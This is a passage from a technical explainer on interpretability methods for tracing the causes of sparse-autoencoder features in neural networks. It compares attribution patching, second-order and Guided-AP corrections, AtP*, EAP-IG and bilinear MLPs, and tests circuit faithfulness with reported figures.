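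Correlations of this size make a graph useful for deciding what to test first, but they are far from showing that each edge is right. Correlations for individual FLUX.1 schnell graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, and pairs with similar predicted influence could have real effects that differed by a factor of ten or more. The comparison also ignores signs, so a graph's correlation would not fall if it showed one feature promoting another that it actually suppresses. The 86 FLUX.1 schnell graphs came from the researchers' own case studies, not a random sample.

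The same study measured the share of a feature's score, excluding the constant part, that the named features account for after pruning. The share was 84% for text features but only 46% for image features, where error terms made up another 30%. Yet the graphs for image features predicted the effects of ablation better, so a graph that accounts for more of the score doesn't necessarily predict the effects of interventions better.

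### Do graphs find causes that simpler methods miss?

Mazur and colleagues also provide some evidence on whether a graph suggests better hypotheses than a simple look at which features fire. For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", the obvious candidates are the features that fire on the words "baseball bat". The graph also pointed to features that fire on words such as "batter" and "glove", which aren't in the prompt's name for the object at all. When the researchers strongly suppressed these, the object kept its shape but lost its identity as a baseball bat in 87.5% of images, against 27.1% when they suppressed the obvious candidates. (A vision-language model that judged the same images put the first figure at only 37.5%, so the size of the effect depends a lot on who is looking.)

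A fairer test gave each method the same number of features. FLUX tends to draw a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. The researchers suppressed one feature for red together with three others, chosen either from the attribution graph or by how often they fired alongside the red feature in 48 prompts. The comparison covered eight prompts with 30 images each.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
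|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three that often fire with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's advantage in producing the right colour was not statistically significant. It did less damage to the object according to the one person who labelled the images, but when a vision-language model labelled them, the difference was smaller and also not significant. On FLUX.1 dev, where only the vision-language model labelled the images, the graph did clearly better on both measures. So the graph seems to add something to plain co-occurrence, though not much on the main model.

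The interventions were also extreme. In the colour test, the researchers multiplied each feature's activation by −80, which the model would never do by itself. The results show that the chosen features can control the colour, but they are weaker evidence about how much those features normally contribute.

### Models whose weights can be read directly

All of this effort goes into getting past the nonlinear function inside the MLP. Someone who trains a new model could instead choose an MLP that is easier to analyse. A *bilinear* MLP has no ReLU or GELU. Each neuron multiplies two linear functions of the input, so the score of a feature on its output is

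$$\sum_j w_j\,(u_j \cdot x)(t_j \cdot x) = x^\top B\,x, \qquad B = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j\,\big(u_j t_j^\top + t_j u_j^\top\big)$$

where $u_j$ and $t_j$ are neuron $j$'s two sets of input weights. (Biases would add linear and constant terms.) The matrix $B$ depends only on the weights. It describes the feature's score for every possible input to the MLP, with no approximation and no trained substitute.

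In particular, it describes interactions. If the stream is the sum of two parts, $a$ and $b$, the score splits into

$$a^\top B\,a + 2\,a^\top B\,b + b^\top B\,b$$

The middle term is the part that neither gradients nor single ablations could assign in the earlier invented example, $(e + a)^2$. Here the researcher can calculate it for any pair of tokens or earlier features before running the model.

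Consider a feature that should fire on "is" in religious text. Let $x_1$ measure the presence of "is" and $x_2$ the religious context, and let the score be $x_1 x_2$. When both are 1, the gradient attributes 1 to each, and the same attributions would result if the score were simply $x_1 + x_2$. The matrix tells the two cases apart:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

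The zeros on the diagonal mean that neither part has any effect alone, so the feature needs both.

For a real feature, $B$ is far too large to read entry by entry. GELU-1L's vocabulary would give more than a billion pairs of tokens. But any symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular directions $q_k$ with weights $\lambda_k$, its eigenvectors and eigenvalues, which turn the score into

$$x^\top B\,x = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(q_k \cdot x)^2$$

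If a few of the $\lambda_k$ are much larger than the rest, a few directions describe most of what the feature responds to, and the researcher can de-embed each of them. However, the $\lambda_k$ may not follow this pattern, and the directions may not be readable.

The explanation is exact only for a single MLP. With several in a row, the score becomes a polynomial whose degree doubles at each layer, and the number of possible interactions soon becomes unmanageable. The attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor still depend on the prompt. The main limitation is that the model must have bilinear MLPs. GELU-1L, GPT-2 and the Pythia models don't, so explaining a feature in one of them still requires a gradient, a substitute or an intervention.

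## How to screen with attribution and verify by intervention

Attribution can score thousands of possible causes in one pass, but some of the scores will be wrong. Interventions give exact answers, usually at the price of one run per cause. A researcher can combine the two by using attribution to decide what to measure, and the measurements to find out how far to trust the attribution. For an SAE feature, the procedure looks like this:

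1. Choose pairs of clean and corrupted inputs and a fixed intervention, such as resample ablation along one path. Estimate the effect of that same intervention on the feature score for every candidate. (If the estimates compare with zero and the interventions with another input, the two will disagree for reasons unrelated to linearisation.)
2. Mark the estimates that are likely to be wrong.
3. Measure three groups exactly: the marked candidates, those with the largest estimates, and a small representative sample of the rest.
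4. Use the errors in that sample to correct the estimates that remain unmeasured.
5. Test the selected causes together, on new inputs.

Sometimes the first two steps are unnecessary because there are few candidates. GELU-1L has only eight heads, so measuring them all takes almost no time. An earlier SAE also has few active features. Kramár and colleagues point out that some SAEs have only 10 to 20 per token, compared with 500 neurons in the MLP, so exact methods stay practical for longer. Screening is worthwhile when there are thousands of candidates or more, as when every neuron at every token position is a candidate. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion such candidates on a 1,024-token prompt.

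### Which estimates to distrust

A gradient estimate treats the feature score as a straight line. Zhang and Wang look at the next term in the expansion, which describes how the line bends. In the notation used earlier, $\hat\Delta$ is the linear estimate, $\delta$ the change in the activation and $E$ the error, so

$$E = \tfrac12\, \delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the measured quantity with respect to the activation, and $\Phi$ is a remainder that shrinks with the cube of the patch size. Their reliability score compares the first of these terms with the estimate itself:

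$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a score near 1 that the error may be as large as the estimate. The researcher can compute the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$ without writing out $H$, which would be enormous. They compute the gradient, take its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiate the result, which requires one more backward pass.

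The invented feature has score $S = \max(e + a, 0)^2$, with $e = a = 1$. Setting $a$ to zero makes $\delta = -1$. The linear estimate is −4, the second derivative is 2, and half the curvature along the patch is 1, so the reliability score is $1/4 = 0.25$. Adding this curvature term to the estimate gives −3, the true change in $S$. The correction is exact because $S$ is quadratic while $e + a$ is at least zero.

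The corrected estimate fails in the dead zone. With $e = -2$ and $a = 1$, both the gradient and the second derivative are zero, so the corrected estimate for raising $a$ to 4 is still zero, while the score actually rises by 4. Zhang and Wang treat $\tilde R$ as infinite whenever the linear estimate is zero, so their rule would at least flag this case. A multi-step version of the correction, which splits the patch into equal steps and recomputes both derivatives at the start of each, does much better. With five steps, it predicts a rise of 3.96.

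A large patch can also make the correction overshoot. If $e = -2$ and $a$ falls from 4 to −1, the linear estimate is −20 and the curvature term is +25. The corrected estimate is +5, although the score actually falls by 4. Here $\tilde R$ is 1.25, which does serve as a warning, and two steps are enough to bring the estimate to −3.75.

The reliability score $\tilde R$ does not detect the error caused by a ReLU's kink. For example, the neuron $\text{ReLU}(p + q - 1)$ with $p = q = 0.8$ has a linear estimate of −0.8 for removing $q$, but the true effect is −0.6. A ReLU is straight on both sides of its kink, so its second derivative at the clean input is zero, and so is $\tilde R$. Zhang and Wang's theory assumes smooth functions, such as GELU, SiLU and softmax. This is a good reason to apply the reliability score to an SAE's feature score and not to the activation, where it would miss errors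 caused by the SAE's own ReLU or TopK rule.

### Where the curvature comes from

The curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function is a poor substitute for the curvature of the whole downstream network, although it takes no extra backward pass. Zhang and Wang compared the two in three models. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting with the local curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction. So for a feature, the researcher should differentiate the feature score through everything between the patched component and the feature, including the LayerNorm.

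On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 on $\tilde R$ flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of the bad estimates, defined as those off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad, which is acceptable if the next step is to measure them anyway. Most of the misses and false alarms seem to be among components with small effects. When the quarter of components with the smallest effects was removed, $\tilde R$ separated good from bad estimates almost perfectly in every model tested.

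The threshold needs to be chosen carefully. On the IOI task with GPT-2, correcting only components with $\tilde R$ above 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every component and used 28% of the compute. In tests on three other models, a threshold of 0.3 selected 7% to 19% of the components, and correcting them reduced the median error by only 10% to 30%.

The table shows errors for attention heads as a percentage of the range of true effects, averaged over the five heads with the largest true effects.

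| Model and task | Linear estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

The second row shows the 82% reduction in error that Zhang and Wang report for Llama-3.1-8B, from 19.8 to 3.5. On factual completion, the same five-step method reduced the model's error by only 8%. On Pythia-410M, using a single step more than doubled the error because the patches were too large for one expansion, as in the overshooting example.

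### Correct an estimate, or just measure it?

A reliability score can flag a poor attribution estimate that correction only partly fixes. In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 has a true effect of 0.765 on the IOI task, the seventh largest of 144, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. Its reliability score of 1.32 was a clear warning. The correction improved the estimate considerably, raising it to 0.404 and the head's rank to 12th, but it was still only about half the true effect, which a single exact measurement would have given.

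The reason to correct instead of measure is to save compute, but the saving depends heavily on how researchers compute the correction. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients, which average the gradient at several points along the patch, would take about 25 GPU-days per task on an 8-billion-parameter model. This estimate assumes a separate calculation for each head, with ten points per head. Their one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, which they attribute to processing all components in one Hessian-vector product.

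This shortcut can give wrong estimates for individual components. If $\delta$ contains the changes to all components at once, each component's part of $\delta^\top H \delta$ also includes its interactions with the others. In the invented example, removing both $e$ and $a$ gives $\delta = (-1, -1)$, and every entry of $H$ is 2. Each component's correction is then 2 and its corrected estimate is −2, but removing either one alone changes the score by −3. The two estimates add up to −4, the correct effect of removing both. Zhang and Wang's formal guarantee uses only each component's own curvature, which requires keeping the components separate. A researcher who uses the shortcut should compare a few of its results with exact measurements.

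When the components are kept separate, the saving can disappear. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact measurements. They ran the measurements in batches of 16 and the products one at a time, so a better implementation might narrow the gap. The next table shows their results for the MLP neurons of Gemma-2-9B on the IOI task. The error is the sum of all absolute errors as a percentage of the sum of all absolute effects.

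| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Measuring the largest estimates exactly | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Integrated gradients for 256 neurons, eight points | 1.31% | 147.1 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Measuring all 14,336 neurons exactly | 0 | 125.2 |

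Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than measuring every neuron in the layer, so exact measurement looks like the better default for a list of suspicious components, at least with this implementation. The reliability score needs the same Hessian-vector product as the correction. If a researcher can compute that product for only one component at a time, it makes more sense to skip the score too, and to choose which components to measure by the size of their estimates and the known failures described below.

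### A small sample that corrects the rest

The table also shows that replacing only the largest 256 or so estimates with exact measurements leaves most of the total error, because it is spread over the other 14,000 neurons. Guided-AP, which Zhang, Zheng and Wang propose, corrects those neurons' estimates too.

It relies on the observation that errors on one prompt often lean the same way. Suppose attribution patching underestimates most neurons in a layer by about 0.01. Measuring a few dozen typical neurons reveals this shift, and adding 0.01 to every unmeasured estimate removes most of the error. In the experiments on single prompts, the method worked as follows:

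1. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Draw 64 neurons at random, eight from each group, and measure them exactly.
3. Take the median of their errors, $\Delta_i - \hat\Delta_i$, and add it to every unmeasured estimate.
4. Spend the remaining 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

The median is better than the mean here because a few neurons have very large errors, which would pull the mean away from the typical value.

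Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with spending the same running time on measuring more of the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, it lowered the average error by 17% for IOI, 26% for factual completion and 20% for subject–verb agreement. The gains on two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were between 11% and 24%.

The sample has to be representative. Applying the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates to the rest nearly doubled the error on two of the three Gemma tasks. Someone who has already verified the highest-ranked neurons therefore can't reuse those measurements to correct the remaining estimates.

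These gains are modest, since attribution patching alone was already within 2% on this measure for all three tasks. Both methods also found almost all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. A researcher who only wants the main causes of a feature may therefore not need the shared correction. The correction matters more for adding up many small contributions or measuring how much of the score remains unexplained.

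The sample is still worth taking because it lets the researcher check how accurate the estimates are on this model, feature and prompt. Samples of 32 or 64 worked about equally well, and samples of 16 were only slightly worse.

### Averages over many prompts

Across hundreds of prompts of the same kind, each component's error may also recur. The second version of Guided-AP therefore measures some components exactly on a set of calibration prompts, averages each component's error, and adds that average to the component's mean estimate on new prompts, which need no interventions.

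The tests used the attention heads of two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with 50 calibration prompts and 100 new ones per task. On factual completion, the correction reduced the error of the average effects by 75% and 79%, although it used measurements from fewer than a fifth of the heads. On IOI, it increased the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B. On subject–verb agreement, it produced no clear gain in either model.

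Selection probably caused the bad result. The method measured each head mainly on prompts where that head's estimate was large, and the estimate's errors on those prompts may differ from its errors on others. Measuring each head on randomly chosen prompts should avoid this, though covering the important heads would take more measurements.

Calibration also takes time. Zhang and colleagues project that, in the settings where it helps, it saves as much time as it took after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. Most people who want to explain one SAE feature will use fewer prompts than that, so measuring more is the better choice for them.

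### Failures with a known cause

Some errors have a specific cause, and a researcher who recognises it can apply a specific remedy.

Attention weights often cause errors in linearised attribution. If only one key changes, the weight on that token is an S-shaped function of its attention score. Suppose the clean weight is 0.998 and the corrupted key lowers the score by 8, reducing the weight to 0.12. The curve is nearly flat at the clean point, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.02. The actual fall is 0.88, about 45 times as large.

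AtP*, an improved version of attribution patching by Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for what comes after. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. This correction matters for a feature whenever an earlier component changes where a head attends.

The other failure that the AtP* paper describes is cancellation. Suppose a head raises an output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.1. If the gradient puts the indirect effect at −0.99, an error of only 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, and the head looks ten times less important than it is. AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect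 effect gives an estimate of 1.0, so the head stays on the list. The average is a poor estimate of the true 0.1, so it is mainly useful for deciding what to measure. Strict path patching from a head into the next MLP doesn't have this problem, because it includes only one route.

A zero gradient at the clean input is a third cause of missed effects. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addresses it with EAP-IG, which combines edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. The method runs the model on several blends of the clean and corrupted token embeddings, usually five, and averages the gradients. This is necessary for measures such as the divergence between the patched and clean outputs, which has its minimum, zero, at the clean input and therefore always has a zero gradient there. The squared change in a feature's score would have the same problem.

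EAP-IG moves all components along the blend together, so it needs much less compute than running integrated gradients for each head separately, and the estimate of 25 GPU-days doesn't apply to it. Moving them together also means that its scores mix each edge's own effect with its interactions, so the two methods estimate slightly different quantities.

Gradients can become noisy as they pass backwards through many nonlinear layers. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' relevance patching (RelP) therefore replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for dividing an output among the parts that produced it.

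| Method | Failure it addresses | Compute beyond attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| AtP*, attention fix | Nearly flat attention weights | Less than two forward passes |
| AtP*, blocked layers | Direct and indirect effects that cancel | About one backward pass per layer |
| EAP-IG | Zero gradient at the clean input | Gradients at about five points instead of one |
| RelP | Noisy gradients in deep networks | Very little |
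| Second-order correction | Curvature along the patch | One more backward pass, for all components or for each |
| Guided-AP | Errors that many components share | A few hundred exact measurements |

Fixing one failure may do little for the others. Zhang and Wang reimplemented AtP* and tested it on Pythia-410M, where it reduced the error by 34% for attention heads but by only 4% for neurons. This is expected, since AtP* was designed mostly around attention.

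### Looking for causes that the screen missed

Exact measurement easily exposes a candidate whose estimate was too high. One whose estimate was close to zero never gets measured, so the error can go unnoticed. Kramár and colleagues offer a statistical check for this. After setting aside the candidates with the largest estimates, the researcher patches random subsets of the remaining ones, many at a time. For each candidate $n$, the estimated effect is

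$$\text{mean effect of subsets with } n \;-\; \text{mean effect of subsets without } n$$

A single run gives information about every remaining candidate. The researcher can use the spread of the results to calculate an upper bound, such as "with 99% confidence, no remaining candidate changes the score by more than 0.2". More runs make the bound tighter.

The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up. If two candidates matter only in combination, a subset that contains both will show an effect, but averaging will spread it over the two. A large effect from a random subset of supposedly irrelevant components still means that the list is incomplete.

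### Checking again for each model and feature

Good results on one model are weak evidence that a method will work on another. The one-step correction helped on IOI in GPT-2 but not in Pythia-410M, and the rankings from plain attribution patching also vary in accuracy. Zhang and Wang compared them with the true ranking of heads using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.72 for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion but 0.35 for Pythia-410M on IOI.

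These studies mostly measured how heads and neurons affect the model's output, so applying their methods to the causes of SAE features is an extrapolation. Zhang and Wang did run one test on SAE features, using residual-stream SAEs at two layers of GPT-2 Small. They estimated how about 2,500 features per layer affect the output on IOI prompts. Estimates from ordinary attribution patching had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the true effects, and the second-order correction reduced the small remaining errors by 82% and 86%.

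That is encouraging for using SAE features as causes, but the test didn't examine what makes a feature fire. Zhang and Wang leave the SAE's encoder, and larger tests on SAE features, to future work. Guided-AP's tests include no SAE features. If the target is a TopK feature's activation rather than its score, the researcher also has to reselect the active features after each predicted change, which none of these corrections does.

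A sensible minimum is to measure 30 to 60 randomly chosen candidates for each new feature and plot the measured effects against the estimates. If the points lie near the diagonal, the estimates are usable as they are. If they lie along a line parallel to the diagonal, the shared shift from Guided-AP should help. If they show no clear pattern, the screen isn't working for this feature, and the researcher should try one of the specific remedies or measure every candidate.

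### Testing the chosen parts together

Suppose every single effect is now exact. Selecting the largest ones can still give a poor explanation, because effects in combination differ from effects one at a time. To second order, the joint effect of patching several components is

$$\Delta_{\text{joint}} \approx \sum_i \Delta_i + \sum_{i<j} \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\, \delta_j$$

where $H_{ij}$ describes how a change in one component alters the effect of another. In the invented example, the single effects are −3 and −3, the interaction is +2, and the joint effect is −4. None of the methods for correcting single effects supplies the interaction. With 1,000 components there are about half a million pairs, so calculating them all is rarely practical.

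These interactions can be large. Zhang and colleagues analysed all 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B on IOI and found that the combined size of a head's interactions with the others was typically 77 times that of its own curvature.

Hanna and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much this matters for circuits. On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, they built circuits of the same size from three sets of edge scores: ordinary edge attribution patching (EAP), EAP-IG and exact activation patching. The exact scores did not always give the most faithful circuits, which suggests that accurately measuring each edge's effect on its own is not enough.

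On IOI, the circuits from exact scores quickly recovered more than 80% of the model's performance, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60%. But on a task of completing phrases such as "diamonds, and other" with the right category, a version of EAP-IG produced a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 edges, and neither set of exact scores did as well. EAP-IG also found more faithful circuits than EAP on several tasks, although its estimation errors were not consistently lower.

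Part of the explanation is that a circuit has to be connected. For subject–verb agreement, the EAP circuits recovered nothing until they had 1,000 edges. The edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP is essential for this task, but EAP scored it too low. EAP also selected many heads but no edges leading into them, so those heads received only corrupted input and had to be removed. An average error rate doesn't show that an error on one crucial edge can harm a circuit more than moderate errors on hundreds of others.

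The joint test for a feature's causes is circuit faithfulness, measured by the feature score. If the score is 4 on the clean input, 0.5 on the corrupted one and 3.3 when only the selected components keep their clean values, those components account for $(3.3 - 0.5)/(4 - 0.5) = 80\%$ of the difference. The reverse test corrupts only the selected components. If the score hardly falls, components missing from the list can probably take over their role. Both tests should use inputs that were not used to select the components.

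Researchers should select components by the absolute size of their effects, so that the selection includes those that push the score down. Leaving these out can make an explanation look better than it is. Hanna and colleagues raise the possibility that their fully faithful circuit scored highly partly because it missed heads that work against the right answer. For a feature, a result well above 100% is a sign of the same problem. The researcher can then look among the unselected components for those that normally suppress the feature.
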